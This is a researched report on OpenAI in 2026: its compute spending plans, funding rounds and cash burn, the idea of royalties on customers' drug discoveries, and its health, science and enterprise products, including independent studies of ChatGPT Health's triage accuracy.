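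| July 2026 | about $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion |

The yearly average fell by almost a third in February and had nearly returned to its old level by July. Part of the increase may come from a change in definition, because the February figure covered compute and the July figure covered "computing power and infrastructure". Even so, investors who took the February plan as a lasting retreat were probably mistaken.

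OpenAI had also raised its revenue forecast for 2030 by about a quarter, to $350 billion. It expected total revenue of about $840 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI thus planned to spend slightly more on compute and infrastructure over those five years than it expected to take in.

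Yet its forecast of cash burn for the same period fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Stan explained that spending could rise while cash burn fell because partners were financing much of the construction. Higher expected revenue would also help. If a partner pays for a data center in 2027 and recovers the cost from OpenAI over the next decade, OpenAI burns less cash through 2030 but still owes money afterward.

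### The $122 billion funding round

On March 31, OpenAI announced that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which included the new money. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. OpenAI was to receive much of the money later. The table follows the schedule in Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026), on the assumption that OpenAI received everything else around the closing date.

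| Investor | Around March 31 | July 1 | October 1 | On conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $15 billion | | | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | | $30 billion |
| SoftBank | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | | $30 billion |
| Others | $12 billion | | | | $12 billion |
| Total | $47 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion | $35 billion | $122 billion |

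Amazon would pay its remaining $35 billion if OpenAI went public or reached a technological milestone. Axios reported that the deadline for going public was the end of 2028. Nvidia's payments were scheduled by date, whereas those in its 2025 plan depended on new capacity entering service.

Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell computing to OpenAI, together promised $80 billion, about two thirds of the round. OpenAI also raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks. It expanded a credit line to about $4.7 billion but did not draw on it, which is consistent with OpenAI having no debt.

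The round was large even compared with earlier estimates of OpenAI's funding needs. Fortune (2025) had reported in November that the bank HSBC expected OpenAI to remain unprofitable in 2030 and to need at least another $207 billion for compute. The $122 billion covered 59% of that amount, or 42% without Amazon's conditional money.

### Cash burn and the stalled autumn round

OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to 杨. Its spending then rose quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), citing people familiar with the company's finances, reported that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than the original forecast. That would leave $41.3 billion for the last three quarters, or almost $14 billion a quarter.

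Part of the overrun may be money that OpenAI had planned to spend in 2027. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gave the February forecasts for both years.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | Two years together |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $25 billion | $57 billion | $82 billion |
| December 2026 | $45 billion | $40 billion | $85 billion |

The two-year total for cash burn barely changed. But the lower figure for 2027 depends on revenue tripling from $35 billion to about $105 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). The $105 billion is more than twice the annualized revenue of late November, which had not grown for two months. If revenue fell 20% short and costs stayed the same, cash burn in 2027 would be about $61 billion.

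In September, OpenAI was also trying to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), which drew on Financial Times reporting. By the end of October, some investors had reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares, and OpenAI had lowered its target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). The round was still open in early December, and OpenAI had given investors more time.

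Investors complained about OpenAI's rate of spending and its lack of clear financial information. They could now buy shares in Anthropic, whose operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, compared with about $13.5 billion for OpenAI. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was "the biggest loser" from Anthropic's stock market listing. OpenAI had confidentially filed for its own listing in June and then delayed it, officially because of public concern about the risks of AI. Some investors told the newspaper that OpenAI also worried about how the market would value a company with such losses.

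The missing $20 billion was not an immediate threat to OpenAI, since it would cover only about six months of the cash burn forecast for 2027. Forlini cited a source familiar with OpenAI's finances who said the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. 杨 reported that OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September.

Both figures are higher than the published funding would suggest. According to Zitron, OpenAI ended 2025 with just over $50 billion in assets, almost half of it in cash. Adding the $87 billion due from the March round by October 1 to that cash gives about $112 billion, and cash burn of $45 billion would reduce the total to $67 billion by the end of 2026. The figures may be higher because Amazon has paid some of its conditional $35 billion, or because OpenAI counted investments as well as cash. Forlini's source could also have meant total assets, since "on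 its balance sheet" does not necessarily mean cash.

The difference affects how soon OpenAI would need more money. After subtracting $85 billion for 2026 and 2027, the July plan leaves $193 billion of cash burn for 2028 through 2030, or about $64 billion a year. At that rate, $130 billion in cash would last into 2029, but $67 billion would run out around the middle of 2028. 鲍 relayed an estimate that the money raised in March would run out in 2028 at the earliest.

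OpenAI also plans to borrow money. But it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes loans expensive, according to the Financial Times report that Dina summarized in December. Large loans would put debt on a balance sheet that had none in March.

### Whether the arrangement is disciplined

OpenAI's approach has advantages. A company without debt has no lenders who can force it into bankruptcy over a missed interest payment. Renting means OpenAI doesn't own chips that may be worth little in a few years, and using several providers means it doesn't depend on one company's construction schedule. OpenAI also raised most of its money before spending accelerated, and it reportedly still had a large reserve in December.

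But partners have to recover their own interest costs and make a profit, so renting may cost more than owning if OpenAI uses the equipment for its full life. Paying extra can be prudent if it buys the right to leave, but it is harder to defend if the contract has fixed minimums. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of OpenAI's contracts have them.

The size of the commitments is the main argument against calling the arrangement disciplined. OpenAI has $665 billion of commitments and $35 billion of yearly revenue, so it has locked in far more spending than existing demand can pay for. It also raised its spending plan by 43% in the five months after presenting it to investors, and its cash burn for 2026 exceeded the February forecast by $20 billion.

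Friar may have shared some of these concerns. Claw Times, relaying a report from The Information, wrote that she had questioned whether OpenAI needed to spend so much on servers and whether slowing revenue growth could support $600 billion of cloud commitments. She also reportedly saw a risk in the overlap between OpenAI's suppliers and its investors. The account is secondhand and describes private conversations, so it is weak evidence of what she thought. If it is accurate, she had doubts about the scale of a strategy that she had publicly called disciplined in January.

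OpenAI has been much more careful about who owns the computing equipment it uses and when it pays for it than about the total cost. The arrangement spreads the risk of weak demand among more companies, but it also let OpenAI order far more computing than it could have financed alone.

### Bubble concerns in December 2026

Financial trouble at OpenAI could spread to its suppliers. Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data center business depend on contracts with OpenAI for a considerable part of their expected revenue, according to 鲍.

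Investors would struggle to tell how far the damage might go. Paul Kedrosky, a partner at the investment firm SK Ventures, has argued that rating agencies may see less of a company's risks when separate entities hold the debt, according to Smalera. Smalera added that investors may not be able to tell from a private company's share price whether the company has guaranteed part of the financing.

Lenders who accept chips as collateral also face uncertain resale values. Smalera cited reports that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia H100 fell from nearly $8 in early 2024 to about $1.70 in late 2025, then recovered to about $2.35 by March 2026. In early December, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia's chips. Both are signs of spare capacity, which critics had predicted in 2025.

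Investors had become more cautious but had not abandoned AI. According to Landymore, one told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble". Landymore also attributed the fall in AI shares to fears of stricter regulation after the midterm elections. Some of the doubts were specific to OpenAI, since Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its November listing and its shares were trading 45% above their initial price on December 4.

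News about OpenAI could still move its suppliers' shares. On December 4, CoreWeave fell 12% and Nvidia fell 8% after a report that OpenAI's revenue growth had stalled. The report explains only part of Nvidia's fall, because Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before.

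## January to October 2026: the proposal to share in customers' discoveries

OpenAI needs far more revenue to pay for the computing it has promised to buy, and in her January post, Friar suggested a new source. She expected AI to move into scientific research, drug discovery, energy systems and financial modeling. In those fields, she wrote, "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created" (IP is intellectual property, such as patents). She did not describe such an agreement or say which customers it would cover. Over the next two weeks, she and Altman explained the idea further, mostly with the example of a new drug.

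### From the post to Altman's royalty

On January 19, OpenAI released a podcast episode with Friar and the investor Vinod Khosla. According to the machine transcript in StationLM's *State of the AI Industry* (2026), Friar imagined OpenAI licensing its technology to a drug developer and getting a "license portion of all its sales" if the drug sold well. She called this a longer-term idea that would align OpenAI's interests with the customer's.

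Two days later, she used the same example on a panel at Davos. She said OpenAI could ultimately do "some real value sharing" and suggested taking "a license down the line to the drug" as payment from the customer, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term* (2026).

Friar's two descriptions differ. A share of sales is a royalty: the drug company keeps the drug and pays OpenAI a percentage. A license to the drug would normally let OpenAI make or sell it, or allow another company to do so. Friar probably meant a royalty both times, since OpenAI doesn't make medicines, but her wording at Davos sounded more like a claim on the customer's invention.

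The panel's moderator, Jessica Lessin, runs The Information, which then published an article headlined *OpenAI Plans to Take a Cut of Customers' AI-Aided Discoveries*. "Plans" overstated an idea that Friar had introduced with "what if". The article itself reported only that she had "suggested" the company could take such a license.

Many people took the idea as a threat to their own work. In *OpenAI's real IP play*, a column for the London newspaper City AM, Armstrong wrote that they heard "OpenAI taking a cut of your ideas" and assumed the rest. On that reading, a scientist or startup founder who had used ChatGPT might one day owe OpenAI part of the profits.

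Kevin Weil, an OpenAI researcher, replied on X that Friar had been referring to large organizations interested in licensing or IP-based partnerships, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. He said OpenAI was open to the idea but was not doing it, and that any future deal would be a custom agreement with a company and would not affect individual users. Weil was more tentative than Friar, who had written that such agreements "will" share in the value.

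At Cisco's AI conference in San Francisco on February 3, Altman added that OpenAI might invest in or subsidize companies that use its models heavily to find drugs, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He imagined spending billions of dollars on inference to cure diseases. OpenAI would partner with a drug company, pay that cost and "then kind of get some royalty on it", according to Briefly's *OpenAI CEO outlines AI revenue opportunities*. He said OpenAI had no such partnerships.

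In Friar's example, a customer would pay for OpenAI's technology through a royalty. Altman was describing research too expensive for the customer to fund alone. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Explores New Economics for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) quotes him as saying that in some of those cases "maybe we think of ourselves as an investor". OpenAI would then risk its own money as well as wait for payment.

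### Four ways to charge a drug company

A company that sells AI to drug developers can charge in at least four ways, and real contracts often combine several of them.

| Arrangement | What triggers payment | When the AI company gets paid | What it earns if the drug fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage fee | the customer uses the model | as the work happens | the full fee |
| Payment per completed task | the AI finishes an agreed task | soon after the task | payment for every finished task |
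| Milestone payment | the project reaches an agreed stage, such as the start of human trials | over several years | payment for the stages the drug reached |
| Royalty or license on the product | the drug sells | after approval, often more than ten years later | nothing |

A customer who pays a usage fee bears nearly all the risk that the AI turns out to be useless. If the customer pays per completed task, the AI company takes on that risk, but only for results the AI can largely control. A royalty also exposes the AI company to failed trials, regulators, competing drugs and the customer's marketing.

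The word "outcome" can obscure these differences because it covers both correctly summarizing a thousand research papers with AI and curing a disease with a drug. OpenAI could base its prices on the first kind of outcome without taking any share of a discovery.

### What a drug royalty is worth

OpenAI puts the typical time to develop a new medicine at 10 to 15 years, according to Mills's *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (2026). Suppose OpenAI's models help a company start a drug project today. The project has a 60% chance of producing a drug good enough to test in people, and that drug has a 10% chance of approval, so the project has a 6% chance of producing an approved drug. Approval, if it comes, takes 12 years. The drug then sells $1 billion a year for ten years, and OpenAI gets a 2% royalty. The 12 years fall within OpenAI's range, and the other numbers are assumptions for illustration.

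1. If the drug succeeds, OpenAI receives $20 million a year, or $200 million in total.
2. With a 6% chance of success, the expected total is $12 million.
3. The first payment arrives after 13 years and the last after 22. Money that arrives later is worth less, because OpenAI could have invested it or avoided raising more in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the royalty is worth about $2.3 million today.

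OpenAI could instead charge the project for usage. Its model for life sciences research, GPT-6 Rosalind, costs $15 per million tokens the customer sends and $75 per million the model generates, according to OpenAI's API price list. A project that sent 40 billion tokens and received 4 billion each year would pay $900,000 annually. Four years of research would cost $3.6 million, worth $2.9 million today at the same discount rate.

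The usage fees are therefore worth about a quarter more than the royalty, and OpenAI gets them whether or not the drug works. The cost of running the model is the same in both cases. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions, and the table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of the royalty today |
|---|---|
| No change | $2.3 million |
| Sales of $10 billion a year instead of $1 billion | $23 million |
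| A 5% royalty instead of 2% | $5.9 million |
| A 12% chance of success instead of 6% | $4.7 million |
| Approval after 8 years instead of 12 | $3.4 million |
| A discount rate of 15% instead of 10% | $1.1 million |

A royalty pays better than usage fees if the drug is a major success, or if AI makes drugs much more likely to win approval. OpenAI could also spread its risk over many projects, but it would need a great many for royalties to matter to a company its size. For royalties to equal 1% of the $35 billion in revenue it expected for 2026, OpenAI would need 2% of the sales of drugs that together sell $17.5 billion a year. That means 17 or 18 approved drugs with sales like those in the example, which would take about 290 projects to produce. If all the projects started in 2026, the royalties would begin in the late 2030s.

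OpenAI would need much better terms to recover the billions of dollars of inference that Altman described. To recover a $1 billion subsidy for a single project at the same odds and discount rate, it would need a 20% royalty on a drug with sales of about $43 billion a year. Such a subsidy would make sense only if the computing greatly improved the odds of success or produced many drugs.

The discount rate also affects who would want such a deal. A large drug company that can raise money at 5% would value the royalty it gives up at $5.2 million and the usage fees at $3.2 million, so it would prefer to pay the fees. A startup that discounts at 20% because it has trouble raising money would value the royalty at $0.6 million and the fees at $2.3 million, so it would gladly give up the royalty.

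Small companies short of cash are therefore the most natural customers for a royalty deal, although Weil said the interest had come from large organizations. A large company might accept one if it doubted that the AI would help and wanted OpenAI to share the risk. OpenAI was poorly placed in 2026 to wait 13 years for payment, since it expected to burn $45 billion that year and had trouble completing a funding round.

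### The objections

In *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, an opinion piece for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) argued that finding candidate drugs is not the main obstacle in medicine. AI can generate plenty of candidates, and they tend to do better than traditional ones in the first safety trials. But they are no more likely to win approval, because later trials remain slow, expensive and prone to failure. Albergotti compared the proposal to offering the novelist Stephen King free use of Microsoft Word in return for a share of the royalties on his next book.

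The comparison is fair if OpenAI supplies a convenient tool and the drug company does the difficult work, but not if a model finds an effective drug that the company's scientists could not have found without it. OpenAI's own tests in 2026 suggest that its specialized model did not yet offer such an advantage, and that a customer facing a royalty on it could have used OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.5, with little loss in performance. In OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026), an updated version of the specialized model scored 27.5% on a medicinal chemistry test, against 25.1% for GPT-5.5, and 21.6% against 20.4% on a genomics test. The gap was wider in practical laboratory work, at 63.2% against 55.8%.

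Proving how much the AI had contributed to a particular drug would also be difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a guide for customers, describes the model as most valuable in early discovery and for generating hypotheses. If a scientist uses it to choose a protein to target, years of chemistry, animal studies and human trials still follow, and the customer may later change the molecule or the disease it is meant to treat. A contract could avoid the dispute by listing projects in advance and giving OpenAI a small royalty on any resulting drug, however much the AI helped. But the customer would then have a reason to list its weakest projects and pay ordinary usage fees for its best ones.

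OpenAI's standard terms give it no share of customers' discoveries. Under its services agreement for businesses, the customer owns everything the model produces, and OpenAI transfers to the customer any rights it might have. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Assigns Output Ownership to User* records the same transfer in the terms for individual users. OpenAI would therefore need a separate contract to collect a royalty, which fits Weil's account of bespoke deals. The customer could still own the discovery under such a contract, since a company can own a drug and agree to pay a percentage of its sales.

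Armstrong thought customers should worry more about dependence on OpenAI than about ownership. Terms of service can change, and a company that has built its research around OpenAI's systems may find it cheaper to accept worse terms than to leave. He expected OpenAI to seek explicit, negotiated agreements in areas such as pharmaceutical research. He advised customers to find out how easily they could move existing work elsewhere before a supplier tries a new way of charging.

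Leaving OpenAI did not look especially difficult for drug companies in 2026. pharmaphorum's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind, its drug discovery AI* listed competing systems from Amazon, Nvidia, Anthropic and Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company owned by Google's parent. Large drug companies also often work with several AI suppliers at once. A supplier will struggle to charge a royalty on top of usage fees as long as another good supplier charges only for usage. OpenAI could avoid this problem by offering the royalty as an alternative to usage fees, as Altman did, because customers who disliked the royalty could pay the fees instead.

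Confidentiality is a harder problem. OpenAI can charge for usage by counting tokens, but to collect a royalty it would need to know which projects had used its models and what became of them, and drug companies guard that information closely. OpenAI does not train its models on business customers' data by default, but that promise does not cover the reporting and audits a royalty would require. OpenAI would also have a financial interest in one company's drug while serving that company's competitors. A contract could limit reporting to the sales of an approved drug, which are often public, but the parties would still have to agree on which drugs counted.

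An anonymous commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, who claimed to know the drug industry's side, wrote that other technology companies had insisted on a share of revenue from discoveries and that "Nothing has ever killed discussions so quickly." The comment is weak evidence because nobody can check who wrote it, and it conflicts with Weil's statement that large organizations had shown interest. Both could be true if drug companies dislike the demand in a routine software purchase but would consider it for a joint project that OpenAI helps to fund.

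### Precedents, and the case of Chai Discovery

AI companies already share in the proceeds of new drugs. Recursion, an American company that uses AI and automated experiments to look for drugs, has agreements with large drug companies that include milestone payments and possible royalties. Isomorphic Labs has deals worth roughly $3 billion with Eli Lilly and Novartis, according to Intelligibberish (2026), a technology blog. Totals like this are usually mostly milestone payments, so the AI company gets most of the money only if the projects go well.

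These companies do much of the discovery work themselves. When one of them hands over a molecule it designed, both sides know who designed it and which molecule the payments concern. OpenAI has a weaker case for the same terms because it mostly sells a general tool that drug companies' own scientists use. It could strengthen its case by assigning its own researchers to a project and paying for the computing, as Altman's investor idea implies.

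Chai Discovery, a San Francisco startup founded in 2024, has done well in the same industry without taking a share of its customers' discoveries. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板* (2026), Chai has no drugs of its own and sells only access to its models, including custom versions that it builds with a customer's data. It signed six drug companies in nine months: Eli Lilly, Pfizer, Novartis, argenx, Bristol Myers Squibb and GSK. In July 2026, it raised $400 million at a valuation of $3.8 billion. It had just under 40 employees and no sales team.

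GSK tested Chai's models before signing. It chose the targets, Chai designed proteins that might bind to them, and GSK made and tested the proteins in its own laboratories. GSK found working designs for every target. The test let GSK judge the AI's contribution within months, without waiting for a drug to reach the market.

People in the industry have long believed that selling software to drug companies is a limited business, and that there is much more money in owning a stake in the drugs. Josh Meier, Chai's chief executive, thinks AI now adds enough value to change that. Chai's valuation shows that investors take his argument seriously, but not how much the drug companies pay.

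The startup Chai began in OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI remains one of its investors. If drug companies pay Chai more for its models, OpenAI's stake in Chai may rise in value without OpenAI having to trace its contribution to any drug. OpenAI can therefore already share in the value of AI drug discovery, though much less directly than Friar described.

### What OpenAI did from April to October

On April 14, Novo Nordisk (2026), the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, announced a partnership with OpenAI that would extend from drug discovery to commercial operations. It included training for Novo's staff and promised human oversight and strict controls on data. Bloomberg's *Novo Taps OpenAI to Speed Development of New Obesity Drugs* (2026) reported that Novo did not disclose the financial terms and already had a research deal with Nvidia. For *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed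 Prescription Drug Development*, The Daily Upside asked both companies whether the deal followed Friar's licensing model, but neither replied.

Nothing public indicates that the Novo deal includes a royalty. Much of the announced work, such as staff training, manufacturing and commercial operations, is not tied to a particular drug that could earn one. The companies could have agreed on different terms for research, but Novo's silence about the price is not evidence that they did.

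OpenAI released the first GPT-Rosalind model two days later to a small group of approved customers, including the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind* emphasized the early stages of discovery. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reported that use during the preview did not count against customers' existing credits or tokens. When OpenAI ended the preview on September 11, it announced that published per-token prices would take effect on October 5. It did not use the free trial to introduce a new way of charging, though that would have been a convenient time to do so.

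At API rates, GPT-6 Rosalind costs 50% more than GPT-6 Astra, a leading general model. A promotion in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card* lets approved Enterprise customers use Rosalind at Astra's price until at least December 31, 2026. A higher price per token is a simple way for OpenAI to take more of the value it creates for drug companies, since it is paid immediately and doesn't need to know what they discover. But individual agreements can contain other terms, so the published prices do not rule out a private royalty.

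Outcome-based pricing made more progress outside science. In August, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completed a task, such as handling a customer support request. Salesforce and other companies were trying similar pricing. OpenAI's offer partly fulfilled Friar's January prediction, but it didn't give the company a share in customers' discoveries.

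Suppose a retailer agrees to pay $1 for each support request the AI resolves. If it resolves 7,000 of 10,000 requests, the retailer pays $7,000, and OpenAI bears the computing cost of the other 3,000. If OpenAI later halves the tokens each request takes, it keeps the savings, whereas the bill of a customer on usage fees would fall by half. Pricing by task could therefore protect OpenAI's revenue as its models become more efficient. The two sides would still need to agree on when a request counts as resolved, but they could check a sample within days.

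On October 20, OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, a startup that builds AI agents to help drug companies manage development. Mills reported that scientists use the agents to monitor studies, track schedules and spot possible delays. OpenAI did not disclose the price. It planned to add the startup's staff and technology to Rosalind, by then the name for a line of life sciences tools. OpenAI's *Rosalind* describes the line as combining the GPT-Rosalind model with Rosalind Workbench, a workspace that connects scientific tools.

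The purchase partly addresses Albergotti's objection, because it takes OpenAI into the stage of drug development where he saw the bottleneck. He expected AI to bring only modest savings in trials, but even a modest gain in speed can be valuable. If better planning brings a drug that sells $1 billion a year to market six months earlier, its maker could gain up to $500 million in sales before the patents expire. OpenAI could charge for that help by use, by task or by milestone, without having to claim credit for discovering the drug.

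By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor any drug company had publicly disclosed a deal that gave OpenAI a royalty on a drug or a license to one.

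## 2026: adoption in health, science and enterprise

Friar's priority for 2026 was "practical adoption" of what AI could already do, especially in health, science and enterprise. Taking a share in customers' discoveries was a longer-term idea. OpenAI released products in all three fields during the year, and its revenue from businesses grew much faster than it had forecast. But by OpenAI's own measure, the gap between its heaviest and its typical business users widened.

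### The capability overhang

Friar expanded on the goal in a LinkedIn post on January 26, after the Davos meeting. Fortune reported on the post the next day in *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing* (Estrada, 2026). Friar called the gap between what AI can already do and the value organizations get from it a "capability overhang." She argued that most people and companies use advanced tools in shallow ways, and wrote that "frontier users" use seven times as much intelligence as the average user.

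Friar's number matches one in OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), published the same month. OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working through a problem before it answers. It compared subscribers to the $20 Plus plan so that everyone had the same tools. A subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. Heavy users therefore asked harder questions and sent more than twice as many messages. Friar's "average" was slightly off, because OpenAI's comparison was with the median. A few very heavy users raise the average above the median, so the multiple of the average would be less than seven.

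OpenAI found the same pattern among businesses. Of the people who used ChatGPT Enterprise in a given month, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used a reasoning model and 12% had never used search.

These figures show that use is uneven, but not that light users are missing out. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes has little need for long chains of reasoning. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objected that OpenAI treats more reasoning as more productivity, and that OpenAI does not mention that it would benefit most from heavier use. OpenAI's main evidence on productivity is a survey of 9,000 workers, in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. Workers whose jobs suit AI would probably use it more and save more time, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the tools from the effect of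 the job.

Friar also reported a different explanation for slow adoption from finance chiefs she met at Davos. They were convinced that AI was coming, but said its use depended on return on investment, clean data and simpler systems. If they were right, better models and more training would close only part of the gap.

### Health tools for consumers

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7 for a limited group of users, who could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. ChatGPT used this information when explaining test results or helping them prepare for appointments. People were already asking ChatGPT such questions. According to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), health care accounted for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages, and seven in ten of those conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. Users also sent 1.6 million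 to 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance.

On July 23, OpenAI opened the product to adults in the United States on every consumer plan, including the free one. The early version was a separate space inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that more than 70% of testers' health conversations took place outside it, for example while planning meals, so users can now let ChatGPT draw on their records in any conversation. OpenAI promised not to use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target ads.

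OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* reported that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health each week in January. By July, the number had risen to more than 300 million. ChatGPT's weekly users also grew, from just over 800 million in January to 900 million by April, and OpenAI's products had more than a billion by September. The share of users asking about health was a little under 29% in January and roughly 30% to 33% in July, so much of the increase came from ChatGPT gaining users rather than from existing users turning to it more often for health.

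Independent researchers Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT Health recognized emergencies in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 patient cases, varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms, and had ChatGPT Health choose one of four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

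The 64 responses covered only two medical situations, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and 28 of the 33 errors involved asthma. The tool made no such errors in a separate test of 128 responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies. The errors seem to occur with conditions that are getting worse but are not yet dramatic.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) questioned the 52% figure. They gave an asthma case of their own to several general models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. The effect reversed with the original cases, where six models underestimated the emergencies 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time in free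 text. But all the free-text errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, which fell between the two most urgent options on the scale.

The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT would fail a real patient. The reply does not show that the product is safe, since the researchers could not access ChatGPT Health and tested other models. It also does not address another of the original findings, that for one patient with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health displayed a link to a crisis line in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it added normal laboratory results. OpenAI wrote in July that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognizing when someone needs urgent care, but the evidence came from its own evaluations.

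### Hospitals and clinics

OpenAI (2026) announced ChatGPT for Healthcare on January 8. Hospital staff use it to search medical research with citations, check their institution's policies and draft documents such as discharge summaries. The first customers included the hospital chain HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and Boston Children's Hospital. OpenAI added a free version for individual American clinicians in April. In July, Israel's Sheba Medical Center became the first hospital outside the United States to sign up, according to *Sheba Medical Center Partners with OpenAI* (Pennic, 2026).

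Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* cited an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians said they used AI professionally, more than twice the share in 2023. The survey covers AI from any company.

On September 1, OpenAI connected the product to Epic, a widely used system for patient records. A doctor can now ask what has changed since a patient's last visit without searching through notes and test results. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians who work with the company rated 99.1% of responses safe. About 39 of their 4,363 ratings were something other than safe. The test measured the quality of the answers, not patient outcomes.

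In November, OpenAI introduced agents that operate other software on the user's behalf. Landi (2026) reported in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* that the companies were trying them on referrals and prior authorizations, the approvals that insurers require before some treatments. This paperwork is a natural place to start because staff can check a completed form much more easily than a diagnosis.

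The best evidence on patients comes from Kenya, where the clinic chain Penda Health built a tool called AI Consult on an OpenAI model. It reads what a clinician types into the patient's record and shows a green, yellow or red alert. In January, OpenAI cited *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study it had conducted with Penda. The study compared 39,849 patient visits and found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment with the tool.

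Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The plausible range was from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not show a benefit to patients. Clinicians with the tool did write better notes and more appropriate treatment plans.

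The trial also produced unusually direct evidence of a capability overhang. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. In 716 cases, the experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. Better use of the tool might have improved care, though perhaps not by much, because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospitalization or death.

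The trial used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). By the time the results came out, OpenAI was selling hospitals much newer models, which may do better. Using GPT-4o cost about four cents per patient. At that price, a billion consultations a year would bring in $40 million, or about 0.1% of the revenue OpenAI expected for 2026. Health can matter to OpenAI's finances only if hospitals pay for user licenses or more expensive work, or if health questions lead people to subscribe.

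### Science

OpenAI's most striking scientific results in 2026 are better evidence of what AI can do than of how widely scientists use it. In September, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reported that one of OpenAI's internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. Customers could not use the model, so the proof widened the gap between AI's capabilities and their use that Friar wanted to close, at least until OpenAI released something comparable.

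The same post describes a result closer to practical adoption, in which specialists at Boston Children's Hospital used AI-assisted research to reach more than 40 diagnoses in previously unsolved rare disease cases. The post doesn't give the number of cases the hospital tried, so the success rate is unknown.

OpenAI showed in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general GPT-6 models could design new proteins, work that scientists usually give to specialized biology models. In laboratory tests of proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2, some appeared to bind, or attach, to each of five target molecules. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026), which summarized a report by Nature's news service.

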